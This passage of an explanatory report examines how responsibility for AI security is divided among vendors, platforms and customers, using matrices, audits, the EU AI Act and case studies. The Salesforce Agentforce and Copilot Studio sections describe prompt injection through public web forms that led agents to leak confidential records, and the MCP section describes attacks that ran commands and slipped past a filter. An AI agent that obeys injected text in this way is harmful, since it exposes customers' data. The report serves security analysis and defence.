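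Even if the result holds, it concerns how to divide responsibility according to cause and foresight. A matrix assigns jobs in advance, and the insurer can still require someone to test the price tool every day. Tibebu and Shemtaga also accept that naming one human overseer can satisfy the last two conditions, though not the first two. An Agent Owner may likewise be held responsible for a payment that it didn't cause and couldn't foresee.

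This is acceptable for a company, which chose to use the agent and benefits from it. Employers already pay for many staff mistakes they couldn't have predicted. It would be much less fair to an employee, who could end up in the same position as the Uber safety driver. The company should therefore be the Agent Owner itself, rather than give that role to an employee.

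## How does a cell become a duty that can be enforced and checked?

Naming a company in a matrix cell doesn't oblige it to do anything. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework names accountable parties but sets no consequences for failure. It leaves penalties, liability and repairs to contracts, regulation and each organisation's governance policy, and tells companies to agree on consequences and remedies with their vendors.

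A duty assigned in a cell can be enforced only if someone has the right to demand the work and failing to do it has consequences. Checking the duty requires evidence that doesn't come only from the party doing the work.

### From an entry to a contract clause

Suppose the matrix for the insurer's chatbot assigns "log model inputs" to the software firm. After a leak, the insurer would need the log to find out which document carried the hidden instruction and whose records the chatbot revealed. But the firm could record only what claimants type, leave out the documents its software retrieves, delete everything after a week, and still claim to have complied.

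The table shows one way to make the entry more definite. The periods and penalties are only examples.

| Step | Result for this cell |
|---|---|
| Contract clause | The firm records the full text of every input to the model, including retrieved documents, with the time and the claimant's identity. It keeps each record for 12 months and supplies any record within one working day. |
| Consequence | The firm repairs a fault within ten working days. After a second failed test in a year, the insurer may withhold part of the fee or end the contract. |
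| Named people | The firm's operations manager keeps the log running. The insurer's head of claims systems answers for checking it. Each has a deputy. |
| Evidence | Each month the firm reports how many inputs it logged, and attaches the cloud platform's bill. |
| Test | Each month the insurer sends marked messages through the chatbot and asks the firm for the records. |

The bill is a useful check on the log because the software firm didn't write it. If the platform charged for 41,200 requests and the log contains 40,790 inputs, the log is missing 410, or about 1%. There may be an innocent explanation, but the insurer can now ask about the missing 410.

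The insurer needs to send enough test messages to find a fault. If the log loses 5% of inputs at random, a test with 20 messages has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the problem, because all 20 would appear in the log. With 60 messages, that chance falls to about 5%. Some faults affect only one kind of input, so the insurer should also vary the messages, using typed questions, uploaded documents and questions that make the software retrieve old letters.

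The log will contain medical reports, so the clause also has to limit who may read it and require the firm to delete old records.

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but many can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The article also says that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight. Better evidence would show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what prompts them to step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

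### Three older ways to record the division

Buyers of cloud and payment services have dealt with this problem for years. The US government's FedRAMP programme requires providers to explain in its template how each control works and where it originates, so that readers can tell who must implement, manage and monitor it. The provider then summarises this division of duties in a customer responsibility matrix.

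Esri, which makes mapping software, has published its matrix for one service. Under this matrix, customers can inherit one telecommunications control from the provider, but they must back up their own users' information often enough to meet the recovery times they have set. Before a government agency uses the service, an official there must review the security documents and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

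Even a matrix that has been through this process can be wrong. In *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), the government hosting platform cloud.gov corrected several entries. For a control on logging out inactive users, it changed the inheritance from "Partial" to "No". An agency that had relied on the old entry might have left part of that job to cloud.gov.

FedRAMP has since added a rule for settings that the provider supplies and the customer must switch on. Under FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026), providers must explain how to secure the most powerful administrator accounts and what the settings reserved for those accounts do. The guide also recommends, but doesn't require, that providers start customers on secure defaults and offer a way to compare current settings with the recommended ones. The grace period ended on 1 July 2026. FedRAMP's *Recommended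 Secure Configuration* states that this guidance supplements the matrix and doesn't replace it for services on Rev5, the programme's older approval route. Rev5 closes to new applications on 11 June 2027, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) would apply to the insurer if its customers could pay by card through the chatbot. The standard requires a company to record which requirements each service provider manages, which the company manages itself, and which they share. The company also needs a written agreement with each provider and must check the provider's compliance at least once a year. Service providers must tell customers, on request, who is responsible for what, so a small customer doesn't have to negotiate for this information. Banks and card companies enforce the standard, which isn't a law, through their contracts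 with businesses that accept cards.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Many SOC 2 reports list "complementary user entity controls", things the service company assumes its customers do. The software firm's report might assume that the insurer closes the accounts of employees who leave. The accountant tests the firm's controls but not the insurer's, so the favourable opinion holds for the insurer only if the insurer closes those accounts. A report may also exclude the firm's own suppliers, such as the cloud platform, and list what it assumes they do. The insurer should copy each assumption about customers into its own matrix and name someone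 to carry it out, because nobody else will check that it is done.

| Scheme | Record of the division | Who checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | A matrix of controls the customer inherits, shares or performs | An independent assessor and the government agency | The provider can lose its certification and its government customers |
| PCI DSS | A list of who manages each requirement | An outside assessor or, for many smaller businesses, the company itself | Penalties under card contracts |
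| SOC 2 | A list of controls the customer should have | An accountant, for the provider's side only | A critical opinion, which may put off buyers |

In all three, outsiders scrutinize the provider's side more than the customer's. This helps a buyer compare vendors, but many of the cells in an AI matrix belong to the customer.

### What an AI questionnaire can establish

The Cloud Security Alliance has built a similar system on its AI Controls Matrix. Bregkou reports that its questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions about the matrix's 247 controls. A company can answer them about its own service, or a buyer can put them to a vendor. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several levels of assurance, with results listed in a public registry.

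| Level | What the company provides | Who checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | A completed questionnaire | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | A completed questionnaire | Software, which scores the answers |
| Level 2 | An ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audit, extended to the AI controls | An independent auditor |

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for managing AI.

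A self-assessment has some value because the company has to go through every control, and a false answer on a public register could embarrass it or help a customer sue. The answers also give a buyer a starting point. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company should document where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins for each relevant control.

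But a buyer can't tell from a self-assessment whether the answers are true. Suppose the software firm answers "yes" to a question about logging. The Alliance allows a "yes" for a control with minor gaps if the company documents them and sets a date for fixing them. The firm might consider it a minor gap that the log leaves out retrieved documents, but those are the most important part of the log for the insurer. Even an honest, complete "yes" describes the service in general on the day the firm filled in the form. It doesn't establish that logging is switched on for this chatbot or that it has worked since then.

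Automated scoring addresses the uneven quality of companies' answers, which customers have traditionally had to interpret, according to IT Brief New Zealand's report on the scoring tool. The Cloud Security Alliance awards its Valid-AI-ted badge to companies whose answers meet benchmarks for completeness and similar qualities. Companies can revise their answers and submit them again, so a better score could mean that a company improved its controls or only its description of them.

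Level 2 is stronger, but the buyer has to check what the auditor examined. When the Alliance launched it in November 2025, a company qualified with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. An auditor had examined the company's system for managing AI, but the answers about individual controls could still be the company's own. The audit could leave gaps, because in Bregkou's comparison ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 97 and doesn't cover five.

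Under the current routes, the audit also covers the matrix's controls. For the two ISO routes, the auditor must now make the submission, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). Buyers should therefore check a Level 2 entry's date and route, and ask whether the audit covered the service they plan to buy.

CoSAI lists the evidence that each party should produce in five categories: governance documents, technical documents, operating records such as logs, assessments such as attack tests, and statements from outside auditors. For example, an agent provider should supply a SOC 2 Type 2 report and documents on how its agent behaves and how people can override it.

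The requirements increase with an agent's autonomy. If the insurer's agent pays invoices under supervision, CoSAI expects someone to test the override every quarter and record the result. If it pays without supervision, someone has to test the shut-off switch every month or after each deployment. These are among the most useful entries in the framework because the tests have a clear pass or fail result.

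CoSAI says its evidence demonstrates that accountability "has been assigned". A policy document or a training record can show that without showing that the work gets done. For the logging cell, the insurer's own marked messages would be better evidence than anything the firm could send.

### When the law assigns the duty

A private matrix binds only the companies that agree to it, and a law can give the same duty to someone else. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about car repairs probably isn't high-risk.

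The Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer, which uses it. A company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, as the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* show. So the insurer might be the provider of a high-risk system it commissioned from its software firm, even if their contract called it the customer.

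Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer can later become a provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways this can happen: putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing another system's use to a high-risk one. This test applies to whole systems and is separate from the computing threshold for companies that modify general-purpose models. For rebranding, the Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently.

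Suppose the insurer buys a finished assistant for summarising documents, and its staff start using it to set health insurance premiums. The insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the software. Its matrix would still list the vendor as responsible for the application's safety, but the insurer would then have the legal duty to show that the system complied with the Act.

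The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. The original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will probably add this prohibition to their terms, so a customer should check for it before putting a product to a new use.

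The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This is close to a legal requirement to fill in part of the matrix. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. For a high-risk system built on the insurer's self-hosted setup, the exemption would probably cover vLLM, the serving software, but not gpt-oss, the model. It is unclear how a company would get a written agreement for a model it downloaded from a website.

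The amendment also introduced fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to sign these agreements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists deployers' main duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and reporting risks and incidents. Deployers that use the system at work must tell the affected employees. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

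That last duty affects the logging cell, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows that it applies only to logs that deployers have "under their control". Anthropic normally deletes prompts within 30 days. That alone wouldn't put the insurer in breach, because the insurer doesn't control Anthropic's records. The software firm holds its own log, but the sample clause lets the insurer demand any record, so a regulator might decide that the insurer controls that log. The 12 months the clause requires would be long enough either way.

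Insurers, like other financial institutions, also count as having met the monitoring duty if they follow the EU's existing rules on internal governance in financial services.

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as health insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on how providers manage quality.

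The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix can't fill that gap. Bregkou finds that the Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 112 and doesn't cover 85. These figures measure how far the matrix goes beyond the Act, not how much of the Act a company would satisfy by completing the matrix.

### What the Air Canada decision settled

A company can also be legally responsible for its AI system under general law, without an AI statute. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned the airline's chatbot. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website, according to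 which passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days, and didn't get the discount.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on misleading information. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot, in effect, as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

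Air Canada also relied on the terms of its fare contract but didn't give the tribunal a copy. Rivers held that the airline hadn't proved this defence. He ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The decision leaves open how a chatbot's supplier and its customer would divide such a loss, which matters for a matrix. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and no supplier took part in the case. If a supplier had built the chatbot, the airline might have been able to recover the money under their contract. The small-claims decision also doesn't bind higher courts, but its reasoning is ordinary enough that other courts could well agree.

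The insurer's position would be similar if its chatbot gave a claimant the wrong deadline. A clause that makes the software firm pay for such errors could help the insurer afterwards, but a matrix row that requires someone to compare the chatbot's answers with the policy documents might prevent them. Air Canada did not note the problem or say it could update its chatbot until Moffatt had sent a screenshot.

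### Putting the matrix into use

CoSAI's plan for introducing its framework has phases of 30 days, 90 days and 12 months. The table shows how the plan applies to the insurer's logging cell.

| Phase | What CoSAI plans | What it could mean for the logging cell |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | List AI systems and vendors, review past incidents and contracts, and find gaps | The insurer discovers that the contract doesn't mention retrieved documents |
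| Next 90 days | Set up a committee, update contracts, put controls in place and rehearse an incident | The firm accepts the new clause, and a rehearsal shows whether anyone at the insurer can read the log |
| Next 12 months | Review boundaries regularly and meet the other parties every quarter | The insurer and the firm go over the monthly test results |

The inventory comes first because a company can't assign duties for a system it doesn't know about. CoSAI expects the inventory to include AI tools that employees use without permission. For each gap, CoSAI's template records the severity, the party responsible, a deadline for the repair and anything the repair depends on.

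The one month CoSAI allows for updating vendor contracts looks optimistic, because a vendor with two years left on its contract has no obligation to reopen it. The insurer should start with contracts that are about to expire and cells where a failure would be serious, and write down a temporary measure for each cell it can't settle yet.

CoSAI measures the success of the first phase by whether every AI system has a place in the framework, every vendor has a category, and every gap has a severity rating. A company could meet all three criteria even if its chatbot logged nothing. For the logging cell, the insurer could instead measure the share of marked messages it finds in the log and how long the firm takes to supply a record.

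The plan relies mostly on scheduled reviews, which can come too late. Anthropic gave two months' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company that reviewed its matrix in mid-September and again in mid-December would have missed the whole notice period. Certain events should therefore trigger an immediate review of the affected cells.

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Safety tests, filters, and whether the log still captures every input |
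| A change in a provider's terms | Who stores prompts, for how long, and who may read them |
| A new tool or source of data | Permissions, and who will announce later changes |
| A new use for the system | Whether the company's legal role has changed |
| An incident or a failed test | Every cell that the failure touched |
| The departure of a named employee | Who takes over, and where providers send their warnings |

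Each event in this table also needs an owner responsible for noticing it. The insurer's purchasing team may be the first to hear about new terms, and its claims managers may be the first to see staff using an assistant for something new.

### When the vendor won't negotiate

CoSAI's plan includes a step for aligning vendors' responsibilities with the framework. A large bank may manage this, but a small insurer will usually have to accept a hosted API's standard terms.

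The insurer can still find out what the provider has promised from standard terms, SOC 2 reports, security settings guides and entries in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, all of which cost little or nothing to obtain. It should save a dated copy of anything it relies on, because online terms change and a company may have to produce the document to benefit from it, as Air Canada discovered. Where the provider has promised nothing, the insurer can perform the duty itself, pay someone else to do it, or record that it accepts the risk.

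The software firm is more likely to negotiate, but it depends on the same cloud platform under the same standard terms. If the platform caps its liability at a year's fees, the firm can't recover more than that for most failures, whatever it has promised the insurer. A firm with $2 million in annual revenue that agrees to cover a $10 million leak would probably go bankrupt before paying. The insurer would do better to ask for a lower limit that the firm has insurance to cover, and for duties the firm can carry out without the platform's help. For example, the firm can do its own logging, because its software assembles every input before sending it to the model.

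From December 2027, the requirement for written agreements on high-risk systems should strengthen small customers' position, at least when they count as the provider. The Act also allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms, which would save a small company from drafting its own. Until then, a small customer's main bargaining power is choosing which data to share. If nobody will promise to log and protect what the chatbot reads, the insurer can deny it access to the medical reports.

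## Does assigning duties make AI systems more secure?

No published trial, or even a before-and-after study, seems to have tested whether responsibility matrices make AI or cloud systems more secure, although cloud customers have used them for more than a decade. The closest experiment is the one in which a safety lead made teams of Claude agents more careful, but it involved no companies.

The remaining evidence comes from incidents and disputes, so it leaves out companies that used a matrix to close a gap before it caused an incident. This evidence can show that a clear division of duties wasn't enough in a particular case, but not how often one helped.

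### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 its customers were responsible for turning on multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Many had left it off, and a criminal group logged in to their accounts with stolen passwords.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security company that investigated the breaches. Mandiant and Snowflake warned 165 organisations that they might have been exposed, but fewer are known to have lost data. The dates below come from CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*.

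| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | Earliest sign of the group targeting Snowflake customers |
| 19 April | Mandiant starts to investigate stolen data from a database it can't yet identify |
| 14 May | Mandiant has by now identified several affected customers |
| 22 May | Mandiant and Snowflake notify law enforcement |
| June | Snowflake says it is "developing a plan to require" multi-factor login |

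The attackers had got the passwords from malware on employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases years earlier. According to SecurityWeek, a password had already been exposed for about 80% of the accounts they entered. The customers hadn't replaced those passwords or limited logins to approved network addresses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* puts the group's gains at more than $2 million.

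The ordinary cloud responsibility matrix clearly assigns all these precautions to the customer. A customer could have checked it, correctly learned that securing logins was its own job, and still have lost its data.

The figures don't show why so many customers left the setting off. Some may have thought that Snowflake protected their accounts. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns about this mistake, and reading a matrix could have corrected it. Others may have known that the job was theirs but put it off, perhaps because a second login step annoys staff. A matrix would have done little to help them. The figures also cover only accounts that the attackers entered, so they don't show how many safer customers had read a matrix and acted on it.

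Snowflake, unlike its customers, controlled the login system, so it could require a second proof of identity from everybody, and it later made this the default. Customers still had to manage their own accounts, so a typical cloud responsibility matrix would have had the same entry before and after the change. Two services can therefore have identical matrices even though one is much safer than the other.

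### Who should choose the default?

Under Google Cloud's "shared fate" proposal, a provider should not only divide duties with its customers but also help them secure their side, through better defaults and tools. *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, a blog post by the vendor PointGuard AI, dates the proposal to 2021.

One argument for making providers responsible for default settings is that it can leave fewer customers exposed and take less work overall. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and ships a protective setting switched off. If 90% of them turn it on, 100 remain exposed. If the provider ships it switched on and 5% turn it off, 50 remain exposed, and those 50 have at least made a decision. The provider can also see who they are and ask them about it. The provider sets the default once, whereas 1,000 customers who each spend two hours finding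 and testing the setting spend 2,000 hours in total.

There is a good case for leaving the choice to customers, though. A program that copies data overnight can't type in a code from a phone, so a rule that suits human users can stop it from working. The provider doesn't know which of a customer's accounts are used by programs like this, how much delay a business can tolerate, or which words a hospital needs that a filter would block. A strict default is especially awkward for existing customers, whose systems may already depend on the looser one. And a customer who hears that a service is "secure by default" may stop checking it.

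Most of these objections apply to settings that nobody can change. If an administrator can switch off a default for a particular account, the customer keeps nearly all of its choice, and the overnight program can have an exception. The provider still has to decide what happens to customers who do nothing, and there seems little reason to choose the less safe option for a setting as well understood as multi-factor login.

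A matrix can record this if its cells describe the default settings. The insurer's row on logins could read: "The provider turns on multi-factor login by default. The insurer's head of IT security approves each exception and reviews the list every quarter." A buyer could then compare what two providers supply, and the insurer would have only a short list of exceptions to check.

Defaults are harder to choose for AI agents because the protective setting often requires a person to approve each action. If an agent sends 500 emails a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, someone spends about 2 hours and 45 minutes a day approving emails. PointGuard argues that such checks don't scale and that vendors who rely on them are shifting the burden to customers. PointGuard sells the obvious alternative, automated monitoring, but the time spent on approvals is still a real problem for anyone who bought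 an agent to save time.

### Salesforce: a flaw or a setting?

Salesforce's Agentforce product lets companies run AI agents on the customer and sales records they keep in Salesforce's software. Three security companies have reported that outsiders could make an agent disclose confidential records by submitting text through a public sales enquiry form.

| Findings published | Found by | What Salesforce did |
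|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Noma Security | Enforced a list of trusted web addresses and recovered an expired one |
| April 2026 | Capsule Security | Fixed the reported scenario and changed a default |
| September 2026 | Zenity Labs | Repaired a gap in the protection based on trusted addresses |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the first flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce fixed it without any dispute over who was responsible for the repair.

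Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about the second problem. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce called it "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. On this view, customers were responsible for switching on the approval step.

Salesforce had a point, because its customers decide what their agents may do, and an agent that has to ask before it emails anyone is much less likely to leak records unnoticed. But a form for sales enquiries is a standard Salesforce feature, meant to let strangers put text into the records. A customer who connected the form to an agent was using two Salesforce products together in a fairly predictable way, and could not fix the agent's tendency to treat a stranger's text as instructions.

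Salesforce then said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, a small news site that cites VentureBeat. The new default may not cover actions that customers build themselves. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an undated page from a security vendor, warns that these actions can still send emails without approval unless the customer turns on confirmation for each one.

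The third set of findings was less open to dispute, because the fault was in a safeguard that Salesforce had built and ran, so only Salesforce could fix it. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce about the fault in June and that Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August, at least seven weeks later. In the meantime, customers could have reduced the damage by limiting which records the agent could read.

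A published matrix would not have settled the April dispute, because the answer depends on the scheme and the column.

| Scheme and column | Who should deal with instructions hidden in a submitted form? |
|---|---|
| Manral, finished product | Mostly the customer |
| Microsoft, finished product | Salesforce |
| CoSAI, finished product | Salesforce, as application developer |
| CoSAI, managed platform | "Shared" |

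Under the CoSAI entries, the form counts as retrieved text because the agent reads it later from the company's records. Both columns are plausible for Agentforce, since customers subscribe to it like a finished product but also use it to build their own agents. Salesforce could have cited Manral or the platform column, and Capsule could have cited the other two. A customer that had agreed on a column with Salesforce beforehand would have been in a better position, but few are large enough to get such an agreement.

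Capsule reported a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which also lets customers build agents. Microsoft treated it as a defect in its own product and gave it an official number and a severity score of 7.5 (Security Boulevard, *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*, 2026). It released a patch on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule's report. Claw Times reports that Capsule found the patch didn't fully stop data from leaking, so customers were still at risk even though Microsoft had accepted responsibility for the flaw from the start.

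### The Model Context Protocol: whose code is it?

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, a software security vendor, published a report on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that many agents use to connect to tools and data. Developers build MCP's official software kits into their own products. One function in the kits starts a tool as a program on the same machine. OX found that in many products an outsider could influence which program this function started, and so take control of the machine.

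OX Security wanted the kits themselves to restrict what they would start, but Anthropic, which created MCP, declined. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said the issue wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change that makes it possible. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic also considered the developer responsible for checking the input.

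Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. OX counted 7,374 servers on the public internet, under 4% of that estimate, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX. Downloads are an even looser measure, since one developer can download the same package many times. But OX did show that the flaw could be exploited in practice, by running commands on six live services with paying customers.

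Anthropic's position is easier to defend than it first sounds. The function is meant to start programs, and developers use it for many kinds of tools. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026), LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, and the main argument was that a universal standard shouldn't limit what developers can run. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, first called the findings "a shocking gap". In a longer comment in Muncaster's *AI Autopsy* (2026), he said the flaw looked more like a failure by applications to check their input, which makes Anthropic's view less controversial.

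Curran also named the main weakness of that view, which is that if every application has to check its own input, the repair has to happen in thousands of places, and some repairs will go wrong for years. Of the ten affected products OX listed, three had a patch when OX published and one carried a warning. For the other six, OX had only reported the problem. This is a small sample that OX chose, and some makers may have had little time to respond, so the true rate of repair could be higher or lower.

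Some developers also tried to do the job and failed. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had added a filter, but OX got past it. The approval step that Anthropic relied on also varies between tools. OX listed five coding tools as vulnerable, and the attack needed some user action in four of them. The fifth, Windsurf, made the change without asking the user. Muncaster reports that Windsurf's makers hadn't answered OX by early May.

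"Developers are not security engineers," OX's researchers told ITPro. That is a fair objection to leaving the whole job with developers, but the kits may not be able to do all of it either. OX proposed building a list of permitted programs into the kits, which would protect developers who never think about the problem. Those who need other programs would have to extend the list, and some would do so carelessly. Snowflake's login setting involves the same trade-off, but a safe default is harder to define for a product designed to run other people's software.

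### What changed, and what a matrix would have added

The changes were mostly to written guidance. Anthropic updated its security policy to tell developers to use this part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with caution. The project's rules, summarised on an MCP page about reporting flaws, now state that this way of running tools "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't isolate a tool from the rest of the machine. Anyone who wants to run tools with fewer privileges must enforce the isolation themselves.

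The project's *Security Best Practices* sets more specific duties for developers whose products offer one-click installation of local tools. They must show the user the complete command, warn that it runs code, and wait for approval. Running the tool in a restricted environment would protect the user better, but this is only recommended. A developer can therefore meet every requirement and still let an attacker in if a hurried user approves a harmful command.

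A large update to MCP followed on 28 July 2026. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a new mandatory login check that blocks a whole class of attacks. The announcement mentions no change to the behaviour OX complained about. The maintainers were evidently willing to add a protection to the standard when they considered the standard itself to be at fault.

Government advice doesn't clearly favour either side. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) lists gaps that need closing before anyone relies on MCP where security is critical. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* attributes much of the risk the NSA describes to how developers implement the protocol. It also reports that, according to MCP's specification, the protocol can't enforce users' consent by itself.

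The published matrices would have been little help, because they don't give the people who maintain an open standard a clear role. Privette's grid has a column for systems based on MCP, but it divides duties between only two parties, a provider and a customer. For a company that buys a coding tool, the tool's maker and MCP's maintainers are both on the provider's side, so the grid doesn't show which of them is responsible in their dispute. CoSAI expects the provider of an agent platform to supply connectors to tools, but Anthropic wasn't running the affected platforms. ETSI's Developers create or adapt a model or system, so maintaining a protocol doesn't make someone a Developer.

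Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, would put tool connections in a platform layer where vendors must enforce sandboxing and permissions. This seems to support OX's position, but "vendor" could mean either MCP's maintainers or the company that built the application, and each could say the other is responsible.

A matrix that listed Anthropic as the owner of MCP would have been out of date. Anthropic had handed MCP to a body under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX first contacted Anthropic about the flaw, and the engineer who announced the July update works for Microsoft. The insurer has no contract with the maintainers in any case, so its practical course is to make the supplier of its agent software accountable for how that software uses MCP, and to isolate the tools itself.

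The insurer might also have relied on a directory of approved tools. OX submitted a harmful test tool to 11 such directories, and nine accepted it. A matrix row reading "use only tools from a directory" would have protected the insurer only if someone had checked how the directory's operator vets tools.

### Could someone test a matrix properly?

Counting breaches would be a slow way to test whether responsibility matrices improve security. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious AI security incident each year and a matrix would halve that rate. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), a one-year trial would need about 900 companies with a matrix and 900 without. Few researchers could recruit that many, and companies are reluctant to report incidents.

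Counting working controls would be much easier. A tester can check on any given day whether a former employee's account is closed, whether a log contains retrieved documents, or whether a shut-off switch stops the agent. If 70% of controls work without a matrix and 85% work with one, about 120 checks in each group would be enough to detect the difference, as long as the controls fail independently. They often won't, because one careless team can neglect several at once, so a careful trial would need more checks. A large bank with dozens of AI systems could still run such a trial alone by introducing the matrix to half of them first.

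People who fill in a responsibility matrix also spend several days thinking about security, which may help regardless of who is assigned each duty. A fair trial would therefore compare three groups of systems: one with no new measure, one with a checklist of the same controls but no owners, and one with the full matrix. If the checklist worked as well as the matrix, naming owners would have added nothing.

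Surveys can answer a smaller question, whether people in a company agree on who holds each duty. A survey that asks security managers who owns AI security will mostly collect their own views, and a sponsor that sells security products has a reason to word the question so that ownership looks confused. Asking several people in the same company separately would be more informative. If the insurer's head of IT security, its lead developer and its claims manager each name someone different for "switch off the agent", the company has found a gap without waiting for an incident. Asking again six months after the company adopts a matrix would show whether they now agree. A tester would still have to check that the person they name can switch the agent off.

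Until somebody runs such a trial, the case for matrices rests on the plausible idea that people are more likely to do a job when they know it is theirs. That is probably true of jobs that everyone had overlooked, such as reading the insurer's chatbot logs. It is much less convincing for jobs that people know about and neglect, as Snowflake's customers probably did with some of theirs. For neglected jobs, a company with a limited budget should first look for protections it can have switched on by default, then use the matrix for the work that still needs a person.
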